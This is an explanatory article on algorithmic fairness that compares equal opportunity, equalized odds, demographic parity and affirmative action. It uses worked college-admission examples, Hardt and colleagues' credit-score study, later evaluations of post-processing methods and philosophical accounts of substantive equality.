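# Equal opportunity and affirmative action as fairness rules for algorithmic decisions and scarce benefits

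## Scores, thresholds and ways to compare groups

Equal opportunity and affirmative action are two approaches to fairness between social groups when an institution hands out something people want, such as a loan, a job, a college place or an appointment with a medical specialist. In computer science, equal opportunity means that qualified people have the same chance of a favourable decision whichever group they belong to. Affirmative action concerns the share of places each group receives, and deliberately raises the share of a disadvantaged group.

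Equal opportunity and affirmative action matter for algorithms because banks, courts and hospitals now base many decisions on statistical predictions about individuals. Algorithmic fairness, the field that studies whether such decisions are fair, mostly uses exact definitions that a set of decisions either meets or fails. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) gave equal opportunity its statistical definition. Affirmative action came into the field from American employment and education policy, where it had a longer history and a looser meaning.

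### From a score to a decision

Suppose a college wants to admit applicants who would graduate. Whether an applicant would graduate is the target variable, the yes-or-no fact on which the college wants to base its decision. Applicants who would graduate are qualified. The college doesn't know who they are when it decides. It has only grades, test results and references, so it cannot distinguish a qualified applicant from an unqualified one with the same record. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) build this limitation into their model in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*.

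The college gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1, which estimates the probability that the applicant is qualified. It then picks a threshold and accepts the applicants who score above it. The threshold can be single, meaning the same for everyone, or group-specific, meaning it differs between groups. Lowering it lets in more qualified applicants and usually more unqualified ones too.

Sometimes several applicants are tied at the threshold score, and the college can admit only some of them. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) uses a randomized threshold for this case. The college admits everyone above the threshold, rejects everyone below it, and holds a lottery among those exactly on it.

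### The four-cell table

Suppose 200 people from city schools apply, and 120 of them would graduate. The college accepts 100. A table called a confusion matrix sorts the applicants into four cells by whether they were accepted and whether they would graduate.

| City applicants | Accepted | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 90 (true positives) | 30 (false negatives) | 120 |
| Unqualified | 10 (false positives) | 70 (true negatives) | 80 |
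| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

In the formulas, Y = 1 means that a person is qualified and Y = 0 that they are not. D = 1 means that the person is accepted and D = 0 that they are refused. R is the person's score and G is their group. For example, P(D = 1 | Y = 1) is the probability that a qualified person is accepted.

- **True positive rate**, P(D = 1 | Y = 1): the share of qualified people whom the college accepts. Here it is 90 out of 120, or 75%.
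- **False positive rate**, P(D = 1 | Y = 0): the share of unqualified people whom the college accepts. Here it is 10 out of 80, or 12.5%.
- **Precision**, P(Y = 1 | D = 1): the share of accepted people who are qualified. Here it is 90 out of 100, or 90%.

The true positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both start from the same 90 people. The true positive rate divides that number by everyone who is qualified, while precision divides it by everyone who is admitted. A qualified applicant can use the true positive rate to estimate her chance of admission, and a dean can use precision to estimate how many of next year's students will graduate.

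A "positive" decision can be good or bad for the person it concerns. At the college, it is the decision applicants hope for, which is also the natural usage for loans and jobs. In criminal justice, "positive" usually refers to an unfavorable result. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) studies scores that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and a false positive there is a person wrongly marked as high-risk.

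### Criteria for comparing groups

The college also has 100 applicants from rural schools, of whom 40 would graduate. It accepts 36 of them, 30 qualified and 6 unqualified. For this group, the true positive rate is 75%, the false positive rate is 10% and the precision is about 83%.

The **base rate** of a group is the share of its members who are qualified:

P(Y = 1 | G = g)

The base rate is 60% for the city applicants and 40% for the rural ones. It describes the applicants, so changing the threshold does not change it.

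**Calibration within groups** is a property of the score, before any decision. It holds if, for every score r and every group g,

P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = g) = r

Calibration means that 70% of the city applicants with a score of 0.7 are qualified, as are 70% of the rural applicants with that score, and likewise at every other score. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if a 0.7 meant 80% in one group and 60% in the other, anyone using the scores would have a reason to treat people with equal scores differently. Some authors, including Chouldechova, use "calibration" for a slightly weaker requirement, that people with the same score are equally likely to be qualified whichever group they belong to, even if that likelihood differs from the score itself. The difference is small. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind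 Narayanan, shows that relabelling the scores turns the weaker property into the stronger one.

About 70% of applicants with a calibrated score of 0.7 will graduate, but the score does not determine whether a particular applicant will. Calibration also does not guarantee equal precision across groups. If most of one group's accepted members score near 0.9 while most of the other's score just above the threshold, Chouldechova notes that precision can differ even though every score is calibrated.

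The remaining criteria apply to decisions. **Demographic parity**, also known as statistical parity, holds if any two groups a and b have equal acceptance rates:

P(D = 1 | G = a) = P(D = 1 | G = b)

Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates across groups, regardless of the target variable. A college that accepts 50% of city applicants and 36% of rural ones fails this test. A looser version requires only that the lower rate be at least 80% of the higher. The college fails that too, because its ratio is 72%.

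**Equalized odds** holds if the groups have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 1 and for y = 0

Qualified people then have the same chance of acceptance in every group, and so do unqualified people. The college narrowly fails because its false positive rates are 12.5% and 10%.

**Equal opportunity** keeps only the half of that condition that concerns the qualified:

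P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = b)

Equal opportunity requires true positive rates to match across groups but doesn't restrict how unqualified people are treated. The college accepts 75% of qualified applicants from both city and rural schools, so it meets equal opportunity, though it fails the other two rules. Hardt and colleagues introduce equal opportunity as a relaxation of equalized odds for cases where one outcome is clearly advantageous. For example, people who would repay a loan should have an equal opportunity of getting it. They also show that an institution can achieve equal opportunity from any score by setting a threshold for each group, while equalized odds may also require some randomization.

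*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) still presents demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration as central group criteria. They appeal partly because an auditor can check them from counts, without knowing how the score works. To check equal opportunity, though, the auditor must also know who was qualified, and a college seldom learns whether the applicants it rejected would have graduated.

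The term "equal opportunity" has several meanings in the literature. Wang, Sridhar and Blei (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Affirmative Action via Counterfactual Predictions*, use "equal opportunities" for a different rule, under which two applicants with the same test score have the same chance of admission regardless of sex or race. The phrase has a wider range of meanings in ordinary and philosophical use. *Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of the Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan textbook, describes views ranging from narrow to broad. The narrow view is that similar people should be treated similarly. The broad view demands much more than equal true positive rates, since it holds that society should be organized so that people of similar ability and ambition can reach similar success.

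### Classification and allocation

A lender with ample funds can approve every applicant above its threshold. If it lowers the threshold for one group, nobody in another group loses a loan. This is classification, in which the lender sets the threshold first and the threshold determines how many applicants are accepted.

A college with 100 places, by contrast, starts with its capacity, the number of places or units to give out, and sets whatever threshold fills them. This is allocation, in which giving a place to one person means refusing it to another. Hospital beds, research grants and special school programmes are also allocated this way. Emelianov, Gast and Loiseau (2022), in *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates*, call selecting a fixed fraction of candidates "fundamentally different from a classification problem", because the limit on acceptances makes candidates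 compete. Bachmat and Livni Navon point out that equal opportunity was first developed for settings without a strict capacity.

When an institution must fill a fixed number of places, the number of qualified people who get one is enough to measure how well it has chosen. Suppose the college in the table above must fill exactly 100 places for city applicants, and it replaces one unqualified entrant with a qualified person it had refused. This swap raises true positives to 91 and lowers false positives to 9 and false negatives to 29. Bachmat and Livni Navon use the number of qualified people admitted as their measure. The price of fairness is how much this number falls when the institution must also obey a fairness rule, and they compute it both as a difference and as a ratio.

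### Affirmative action in words and in models

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Affirmative Action* (2001) defines the term as positive steps to bring more women and minorities into areas of work, education and culture that used to exclude them. This includes searching more diligently for candidates, but the disputed part is preferential selection. The narrower sense relevant to decision rules covers measures that deliberately raise a disadvantaged group's share of places, such as quotas, reserved places and score bonuses.

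Formal models usually reduce affirmative action to demographic parity. *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality* (Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2018) explicitly defines it as a constraint that makes selection rates equal between two groups. Wang and colleagues instead require that applicants receive the decision they would have received had they been born into another group, with whatever test score they would then have achieved. In their model, this also implies demographic parity. There is a basis for equating affirmative action with demographic parity, because when two groups differ greatly in the qualities a task calls for, imposing equal rates "corresponds to preferential treatment", as Cynthia Dwork and colleagues write in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011).

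Still, demographic parity is only one form of affirmative action, and a strict one. It gives each group the same share of the places as it has of the applicants, so the rural applicants, who are a third of the college's pool, would receive a third of its places. The medical school of the University of California at Davis, which reserved 16 of its 100 places for minorities in the 1970s, would have met demographic parity only if minorities had made up 16% of its applicants. A score bonus does not fix any group's share. Demographic parity also does not always help the group it is supposed to help. If the number of places is not fixed, an institution can equalize acceptance rates by refusing more people from the favoured group, which Mouzannar and colleagues call under-acceptance. The other group then receives a larger share of the places but no more places than before. A result about demographic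 parity is therefore evidence about an affirmative action policy only to the extent that the policy comes close to equalizing acceptance rates.

### Two example populations

The rules' results differ most clearly when groups have different base rates, or when the score is more informative about one group than about another (an information gap). Two invented populations show these conditions separately. Each population has two groups, A and B, of 500 people. The scores are calibrated within groups, so of 300 people with a score of 0.8, 240 are qualified.

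| Population | Group | People at each score | Qualified | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One: different base rates | A | 300 at 0.8; 200 at 0.3 | 300 | 60% |
| One: different base rates | B | 100 at 0.8; 400 at 0.3 | 200 | 40% |
| Two: information gap | A | 100 at 0.9; 200 at 0.7; 200 at 0.1 | 250 | 50% |
| Two: information gap | B | 250 at 0.6; 250 at 0.4 | 250 | 50% |

In Population One, the same two scores occur in both groups, but more people in group A have the high one. In Population Two, the groups are equally qualified overall, but the score separates qualified from unqualified people well in group A and poorly in group B. A person in group A with a score of 0.9 is almost certain to be qualified and one with a score of 0.1 is unlikely to be, while everyone in group B has a roughly even chance. Group B's scores are still perfectly calibrated. Giving all 500 of its members a score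 of 0.5 would also be calibrated, but it would not help a college choose among them.

Gaps like this arise when an institution has thinner records on some people than on others. Bachmat and Livni Navon mention patients whose medical histories differ in quality, and newly appointed researchers competing for grants against established ones. In their formal definition of the gap, at every cutoff above some point on the scale, one group has at least as large a share of its members above the cutoff as the other. This holds for group A relative to group B from 0.4 upwards.

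### Three positions

Hardt and colleagues would have the same fraction of qualified people succeed in every group. Defenders of affirmative action would have institutions consider each group's share of places and raise it for groups that have been at a disadvantage. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that it is often better to estimate each person's score as accurately as possible and then apply the same threshold to everyone, regardless of group.

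## The case for equal opportunity

When Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity in 2016, the White House had just called for "equal opportunity by design" in areas such as credit scoring, but institutions had no established method for achieving it. Hardt and colleagues reject the simple approach of leaving race, sex and other protected characteristics out of the data, because other facts about a person often reveal them. Their case for equal opportunity starts from two objections to demographic parity, another common approach. They credit both objections to earlier work by Dwork and colleagues.

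### Two objections to demographic parity

The first objection is that demographic parity lets an institution choose carefully in one group and carelessly in another. Suppose the college from the earlier example accepts the most promising half of its 200 city applicants, then picks half of its 100 rural applicants at random. The acceptance rates match, so the college satisfies demographic parity. But 90 of the 100 city entrants would graduate, compared with about 20 of the 50 rural ones, and a qualified rural applicant has no better chance of admission than an unqualified one. The college need not intend any harm. Hardt and colleagues point out that this can happen naturally when an institution has little or no past data on one of the groups.

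Equal opportunity allows the college to use a lottery, but the college would then have to accept many more unqualified applicants. It accepts 75% of qualified city applicants. To give qualified rural applicants the same chance by lottery, it would have to accept 75 of the 100 rural applicants, 45 of them unqualified. When it used its scores, it reached the same true positive rate with only 6 unqualified entrants.

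The second objection is that demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor when base rates differ. If the college knew exactly who would graduate, it would accept 60% of city applicants and 40% of rural ones. Demographic parity would require it to turn away people who would graduate, accept people who would not, or both. Hardt and colleagues think a perfect predictor can hardly count as discriminatory, since it reproduces the actual outcome.

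The two objections to demographic parity differ in strength. The first concerns what the rule permits, and an institution that cares about both groups can avoid the problem by picking the best candidates in each. The second applies however careful the institution is, but it assumes that the actual outcome is a fair basis for the decision. Someone who thinks injustice caused the difference in base rates has less reason to accept this objection.

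### Why the rule looks at the target variable

Demographic parity has both problems because it ignores whether people are qualified. Hardt and colleagues therefore compare qualified people in one group with qualified people in another. Equalized odds allows the decision to vary with group membership only through the target variable. A group with a larger share of qualified people can have a higher acceptance rate, but the institution cannot use group membership as a proxy for qualification.

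A perfect predictor meets this condition because it accepts every qualified person and no unqualified person in any group. More generally, Hardt and colleagues argue that the condition becomes easier to meet as prediction improves, so the same kind of work can improve both fairness and accuracy.

Hardt and colleagues' criterion uses the outcome that the institution is already trying to predict, so the institution also avoids having to judge how similar people are. Dwork and colleagues had proposed that similar people should receive similar decisions, which requires a measure of how similar any two people are for the task at hand. Hardt and colleagues agree that fairness depends on the task, but they doubt that anyone can easily find such a measure.

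Equal opportunity is less strict than equalized odds. If the college has better information about city applicants, it may use that information to reject more of the unqualified ones, as long as qualified applicants from both kinds of school have the same chance of admission.

### Deriving the rule from an existing score

An institution can apply either criterion without rebuilding its prediction model. Hardt and colleagues adjust the model's decisions in a separate step after training, now known as post-processing. The institution needs past records of scores, groups and outcomes to design the adjustment, but only a person's score and group to decide a new case.

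The first step is to draw a curve for each group. For every possible threshold, the institution works out the false positive rate and the true positive rate, and plots the first on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical one. The result is a receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve. A curve closer to the top left corner means that the score separates qualified from unqualified people better. Population Two, the invented population with an information gap, gives these points:

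| Group | People accepted | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Score of 0.9 | 4% | 36% |
| A | Scores of 0.7 and 0.9 | 28% | 92% |
| B | Score of 0.6 | 40% | 60% |
| A or B | Everyone | 100% | 100% |

The second step is to pick a point at the same height on each group's curve. These points have the same true positive rate, which is all that equal opportunity requires. Each point corresponds to a threshold, so the institution gets one threshold per group.

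The third step is to find the best height for the line. Suppose the college has no limit on places, and it gains one unit for each qualified person it accepts and loses one for each unqualified person it accepts.

| Common true positive rate | Gain from A | Gain from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 80 | 30 | 110 |
| 60% | 114 | 50 | 164 |
| 92% | 160 | 10 | 170 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total rises to a single peak at a common rate of 92% and then falls. Hardt and colleagues show that this shape is general, because the loss is a convex function of the common rate. A computer can therefore find the best rate by ternary search, which compares two rates inside the range, discards the end section that cannot contain the best one, and repeats.

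At a true positive rate of 92%, the college accepts everyone in group A with a score of 0.7 or more. In group B, it accepts everyone with a score of 0.6 and picks 200 of the 250 people with a score of 0.4 by lottery. It needs the lottery only because the invented scores take so few values. If scores were continuous, an institution could reach any true positive rate it wanted with one fixed threshold for each group.

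Equalized odds is harder to reach because the groups must have the same true and false positive rates, so they must share a single point on the graph. Fixed thresholds can achieve this only where the curves cross, and two curves may meet only at the ends, where the institution accepts nobody or everybody. The institution can solve this by making decisions about the better-predicted group partly random. Choosing at random between two thresholds can produce any point on the straight line between them, so the institution can move that group from its higher curve to a point on the lower one.

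In Population Two, the best point both groups can share is group B's, with a false positive rate of 40% and a true positive rate of 60%. To give group A the same rates, the college can accept everyone in group A with a score of 0.9 and 37.5% of the rest by lot, so someone with a score of 0.7 has the same chance as someone with 0.1. The college's total gain is then 100, compared with 210 if it had no fairness rule and used a threshold of 0.5 for everyone. Group B gets the same decisions either way, so equalized odds harms qualified members of group A here without helping anyone in group B.

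Hardt and colleagues also prove that adjusting a good score afterwards works almost as well as building fairness in from the start. For qualified and unqualified people in each group, they compare the share who fall above each threshold under the institution's score and under the best possible score. If the largest difference is d, the adjusted rule's expected loss is at most 2√2 × d higher than that of the best possible fair rule, for a suitably bounded measure of loss. This guarantee only compares fair rules with each other, so a fair rule derived from an excellent score may still be much less profitable than an unconstrained one.

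### The credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues tried the rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, which ranged from 300 to 850. The data came from a Federal Reserve report and covered four groups: Asian, white non-Hispanic, Hispanic and black. The study treats a person as having defaulted if, within the next 18 to 24 months, they fell 90 days or more behind on payments for any of their accounts. People who did not default counted as qualified.

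The study assumes a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default. This matches a score of 620, a common cutoff for the best loan rates at the time. This lender loses about 4.6 times as much by accepting a defaulter as by refusing someone who would have paid. Hardt and colleagues then computed the most profitable policy under each rule.

| Rule | How the lender decides | Share of maximum profit |
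|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | A threshold for each group, at the score where 82% of that group do not default | 100% |
| Single threshold | One threshold, at the score where 82% of all borrowers do not default | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | A threshold for each group, giving non-defaulters the same chance | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Two thresholds for each group, with a lottery for people between them | 80.2% |
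| Demographic parity | A threshold for each group, giving all groups the same acceptance rate | 69.8% |

Equal opportunity cost the lender 7.2% of its maximum profit, compared with 30.2% for demographic parity. Under the single threshold, black people who would not default had a much harder time getting a loan than non-defaulters in other groups. Demographic parity made it easiest for them. The thresholds for equal opportunity fell between those of the other two rules.

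Equalized odds cost the lender more than equal opportunity because the score predicted default most accurately for white borrowers. Equal opportunity lets the lender use that accuracy to refuse more white borrowers who would default, while equalized odds makes the lender treat every group as if the score were as inaccurate as it is for the group it predicts worst. Under equalized odds the lender also lends more cautiously, which makes loans slightly harder to get for non-defaulters in all groups.

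These figures describe a hypothetical lender in 2003. The study measured default on any account, whereas a lender would normally consider default on the new loan. At a score of 620, 18% of people defaulted on some account, but only about 2% defaulted on a given new loan. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader measure because it shows the difference between their two criteria more clearly.

Which rule keeps more of the college's gain also depends on the data. In Population Two, with the gains and losses used above, demographic parity keeps 200 of the 210 units and equal opportunity only 170. Equalizing acceptance rates loses little there because the base rates are equal, while equal opportunity loses more because the college has poor information about group B. Even in Population One, where base rates differ, demographic parity keeps 160 of 240 units and equal opportunity 150. The credit study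 shows that equal opportunity can lose much less than demographic parity, but not that it usually does.

### Who pays for poor prediction

Another argument for equal opportunity, made by Hardt and colleagues, is that it moves the burden of uncertainty from the group being assessed to the institution, which can reduce it. Without the rule, a lender that only maximizes profit may decide that learning to assess a small group is not worth the effort. It then refuses many of the group's qualified members because it cannot tell them apart from the rest.

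In Population Two, with a single threshold of 0.5, qualified people have a 92% chance of being accepted in group A and a 60% chance in group B, only because the college knows less about group B. Under equal opportunity, qualified people in both groups have a 92% chance. To achieve this, the college accepts 220 unqualified people from group B instead of 100, and its total gain falls from 210 to 170.

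The college can recover the loss with better information. If group B's scores became as informative as group A's, a single threshold would satisfy equal opportunity, and the college would gain 320. The improvement is worth 150 units to a college bound by equal opportunity and 110 to one that is not, so the rule strengthens the incentive to invest in better data. Hardt and colleagues expect the incentive to be stronger still under equalized odds, because the loss from predicting badly for a small group is then out of proportion to the group's size. Whether real institutions respond this way is disputed.

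Equal opportunity can burden applicants as well as the institution. In Population One, a single threshold of 0.5 gives qualified people an 80% chance of admission in group A and a 40% chance in group B. With the same gains and losses as before, the college loses the least money by equalizing these chances if it lowers group A's to 40%. Much of the burden then falls on the many qualified members of group A who lose their places, and nobody in group B gains. This can happen because equal opportunity requires the two chances to be equal but lets the institution decide how high they are.

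An institution could also keep its thresholds and collect data that bring its predictions closer to people's actual outcomes. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) recommends doing this for groups with lower average scores instead of lowering the threshold for them. Hardt and colleagues likewise advise investing in better features and more data first, and adjusting thresholds only when that is no longer an option.

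### Two causal stories with the same statistics

Hardt and colleagues state that their criterion cannot settle whether a decision is fair. They call it "oblivious" because it depends only on the statistics of outcomes, groups and scores, and not on what the score is made of or why it is related to the group. They demonstrate the problem with two scenarios that have identical statistics but opposite moral implications.

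Both scenarios have two groups of equal size, coded G = 1 and G = −1. Y = 1 still means qualified, but in this example unqualified is coded as Y = −1. About 88% of the first group and 12% of the second are qualified.

In the first scenario, the institution knows something about each applicant that depends only on whether they are qualified, such as their financial record. It equals Y plus random noise, where the noise has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Group membership says nothing more about the record once Y is known. But because the groups have different base rates, the institution predicts better if it adds the group itself to the score:

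best score = G + record

This looks like profiling, because applicants from the second group need a much better record to get the same score. For example, an applicant from the first group with a record of −0.5 and one from the second with a record of 1.5 both score 0.5. A score based on the record alone satisfies equalized odds and seems plainly fairer.

In the second scenario, the institution knows each applicant's wealth, and wealth directly affects whether they will repay. Members of the first group tend to be richer. Two people with equal wealth w are equally likely to repay, whichever group they belong to, with probability

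P(Y = 1 | wealth = w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2w))

The best score is now simply wealth. It does not use the group at all, yet it violates equalized odds. To satisfy the criterion, the institution has to subtract the group:

adjusted score = wealth − G

Suppose two applicants, one from each group, both have a wealth of 0.5 and about a 73% chance of repaying. The adjustment gives the applicant from the richer group a score of −0.5 and the applicant from the poorer group a score of 1.5. These are the same numbers as in the first scenario, but here the two applicants are equally wealthy and equally likely to repay.

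Hardt and colleagues choose the distribution of wealth so that outcomes, groups, best scores and adjusted scores have the same joint distribution in both scenarios. A test that uses only these quantities must therefore give the same result for both. Seeing the individual features helps little, because the same data are consistent with both causal explanations. Telling the scenarios apart requires knowing what the features mean and how they came about.

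"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" concludes that neither meeting nor violating the criterion proves whether a decision is fair. The paper offers the criterion as a way to find and measure possible problems for experts in the area to investigate. It also warns that the target variable may itself be unreliable or biased, in which case equal true positive rates mean little.

The second scenario also brings equal opportunity closer to affirmative action. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment there can amount to "some sort of affirmative action", since it shifts the best available score according to group. They justify the shift as compensation for uncertainty, which makes the score more closely related to group than the target variable is. *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) similarly argues that modern American antidiscrimination law is likely to treat most algorithmic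 fairness methods as affirmative action. Equal opportunity still differs from demographic parity in that its adjustment shrinks to nothing as prediction approaches perfection, while demographic parity requires one wherever base rates differ.

### Later evidence on adjusting decisions after training

Post-processing became a standard way to equalize error rates, as *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) notes. Many researchers assumed that such a simple method must be inferior and developed alternatives that change the training data or process. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested that assumption on more than 11,000 models and six datasets, mostly from US Census Bureau surveys. They took the most accurate model for each task, whatever method had produced it, and set group-specific thresholds to reach different levels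 of equalized odds. At every level, the adjusted model was at least as accurate as all the others, within the margin of error.

Cruz and Hardt also found that institutions can reduce the need for lotteries by accepting a small gap in error rates, such as five percentage points. Each group can then stay closer to its own best threshold, and in their example the randomization disappears. Their results cover data in tables, not images or text, and they leave open whether institutions should equalize error rates at all. Hardt also co-wrote the 2016 paper, so independent tests are useful.

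In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) tested fairness methods under harder conditions. They trained models on artificial records designed to protect real people's privacy. Making such records adds noise and can widen gaps between groups. They used four datasets, three kinds of model and 20 repetitions. Across all types, fairness methods narrowed the gap in true positive rates in 72.6% of about 21,000 comparisons, by 12 percentage points on average. On a combined measure of fairness and predictive performance, post-processing beat changes to the training data in 72.8% of comparisons and changes to the training process in 79.2%. Each comparison used the best-scoring version of each type of method.

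Both studies compare methods to find the best one. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, September 2026) tests whether post-processing works reliably. Narla applied a widely used tool, Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, in eight evaluations in fields from criminal justice to education. Two of them use the same law school data, so there are seven independent sources. Narla trained two or three standard models for each evaluation, which gave 21 combinations of model and evaluation, and imposed demographic parity and equalized odds separately. The table shows the gaps between the most and least favoured groups before and after each adjustment for the gradient boosting models.

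| Evaluation | Groups compared by | Gap in acceptance rates, under demographic parity | Gap in error rates, under equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Race | 0.857 → 0.571 | 1.000 → 0.659 |
| Income | Race | 0.302 → 0.373 | 0.767 → 0.417 |
| Law school | Race | 0.351 → 0.030 | 0.528 → 0.007 |
| Law school, second evaluation | Race | 0.342 → 0.014 | 0.518 → 0.016 |
| Consumer loans | Income band | 0.024 → 0.018 | 0.053 → 0.049 |
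| Agricultural business loans | Type of business | 0.009 → 0.031 | 0.073 → 0.177 |
| Use of health care | Race | 0.092 → 0.013 | 0.056 → 0.039 |
| School mathematics | Sex | 0.237 → 0.215 | 0.314 → 0.114 |

Narla finds that the adjustment helps most where the original gap is large. The demographic parity constraint narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 combinations that started above 0.2, and widened it in 3 of the 4 that started below 0.05. The evidence that it widens small gaps is weak, because all four combinations come from the two lending datasets and the increases were small; the largest was from 0.009 to 0.031.

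The failures among the large gaps were mostly measurement problems. The reoffending test data contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and in a group that small, one person's result can move the rate from 0% to 100%. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, 13 of the 14 combinations improved. The remaining combination also improved once he chose the thresholds on records not used to train the model.

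These counts are for demographic parity. Under equalized odds, which is closer to equal opportunity, the gap in error rates narrowed in 15 of the 21 combinations. Narla did not test equal opportunity by itself. The study also does not isolate how much the fairness constraint reduced performance, because the tool changed what the models were optimized for. After adjustment, for example, the gradient boosting model for consumer loans predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income band. The predicted rates were nearly equal across bands, but they were twice the actual rate, so the predictions would have been of little use to the lender.

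Post-processing can also move errors around without reducing them. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, used 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario to build a stand-in for the commercial systems that predict which students will finish their programmes. Colleges cannot normally alter such systems, so the researchers used six methods to adjust only the stand-in's output. A positive decision here is a prediction that the student will finish, so no adviser contacts them.

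Before these adjustments, the system correctly predicted success for 92.1% of successful domestic students and 98.1% of successful international students. One method lowered the common threshold and raised the domestic figure to 94.8%, which brought the college closer to equal opportunity. But the share of struggling domestic students whom the system missed rose from 43.8% to 49.9%. The equal opportunity measure does not capture this change because it covers only students who succeed, not the struggling students who most need an adviser.

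Two of the six methods widened the gap between domestic and international students. McConvey and colleagues had set them to treat the smallest group as disadvantaged, but international students, the smaller group, already had the more favourable predictions. When the researchers instead identified the disadvantaged group from the observed gap, one of these two methods narrowed it. Inaccurate records of group membership are another problem. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026), a study of credit default, cites earlier work in which they made adjustments for equalized odds deteriorate quickly.

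## The case for affirmative action

A college that could predict perfectly who would graduate would satisfy equal opportunity, even though it would admit a smaller share of rural applicants than of city applicants. Defenders of affirmative action can still object, because most of their reasons for raising a group's share do not depend on how accurately the college identifies qualified applicants.

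### Reasons to raise a group's share

One reason for affirmative action is to compensate people for past wrongs. If a state spent far less on rural schools than on city ones, it owes something to the people it held back, and a college place is one way to compensate them. Equal opportunity cannot do this because it protects only people who are qualified now, and the past wrong may be why others are not. If 30 of the 60 unqualified rural applicants could have graduated had they gone to better schools, equal opportunity still gives them no claim to a place.

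Critics object that compensation through affirmative action can burden and benefit the wrong people. The city applicant who loses a place did not underfund the rural schools, and the rural applicant who gains it may have gone to a good private one. Defenders usually reply that the refused applicant had no right to the place, since he would have won it partly through advantages that the injustice gave him. This reply is sound for applicants who did benefit from the injustice, but living in a city is only a rough sign of having benefited. Compensation therefore supports measures for people who were harmed better than it supports equal acceptance rates for whole groups.

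Correcting biased evaluation is the reason for affirmative action closest to equal opportunity. If referees underrate rural applicants, a college can cancel the error by setting a lower threshold for them, and it can find the right threshold by comparing true positive rates between groups. This comparison requires accurate records of who was qualified, and those records may contain the same bias as the references, for instance if lecturers also mark rural students down. A target for the group's share of places does not require such records, but it may be too high or too low if nobody knows how large the bias is.

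The arguments from integration and diversity concern what happens after admission. A medical school may want doctors who will work in every district, and a police force may want officers from every neighbourhood it patrols. These benefits depend on how many members of each group are present, but under equal opportunity that number depends on what share of each group's applicants are qualified. If only 5% of a group's 500 applicants were qualified, a perfect predictor would accept 25 of them and still satisfy equal opportunity. Refused applicants have a weaker complaint here, because the institution is choosing people who serve its purposes, not rewarding past achievement. But the argument needs evidence that increasing a group's share brings the benefits.

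### Formal and substantive equality of opportunity

The remaining reason is fair life chances, the idea that people's prospects over a lifetime should not depend on the circumstances of their birth. In *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2022) contrast this with a fair contest, in which the most qualified person wins and irrelevant traits don't count. Formal equality of opportunity requires only a fair contest, while substantive equality of opportunity also requires that people have had a fair chance to become qualified.

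The philosopher Bernard Williams used the example of a warrior society to show that a contest can be formally fair yet leave some people no realistic chance of winning. In his example, anyone may compete to become a warrior, but only warriors' children have had the food and training to win.

The legal scholar Joseph Fishkin describes an intermediate position, "formal-plus", for cases where the contest is inaccurate. Arif Khan and colleagues give the example of the SAT, an American college entrance test, which overstates the potential of students who can afford a lot of preparation and understates that of students who cannot. Formal-plus equality gives the underrated students bonus points so that the test's errors no longer depend on a student's group. Khan and colleagues classify Hardt and colleagues' equal opportunity as formal-plus because it measures unfairness by the gap in error rates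 between groups.

Once the test is accurate, formal-plus equality requires no further correction. But in Williams's society, the warriors' children may really be the best fighters, because people can turn privilege into qualifications before the contest starts. Arif Khan and colleagues call this the "before" problem. There is also an "after" problem, in which the person who gets a job gains training and experience that help with the next application, while the person who was refused falls further behind. Both problems can occur even when true positive rates are equal at each stage.

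Two theories of substantive equality are especially influential in this field. John Rawls held that people with the same talent, and the same willingness to use it, should have the same prospects wherever they started in society. The economist John Roemer proposed comparing each person with others in the same circumstances. On this view, two people who each do better than 80% of those from their own background have made the same effort, even if one background is more privileged.

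Arif Khan and colleagues apply the theories to a college that admits by test score, where one group scores lower because of its circumstances. A single threshold excludes almost all of that group. Roemer's approach gives the same decision to applicants at the same percentile of their own groups. Rawls's approach also admits both the more and the less privileged student, then gives the less privileged one tutoring and a scholarship because she will have to work harder to succeed.

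If the college admits everyone above the 80th percentile of their own group, it accepts 20% of each group. Roemer's approach therefore leads to demographic parity. It also avoids the problem of careless selection that Hardt and colleagues raised, since the college takes the strongest candidates from each group. The approach relies on the assumption that the gap between the groups comes entirely from circumstances. A critic who thinks part of the gap reflects people's own choices will reject equal percentiles as a measure of equal effort.

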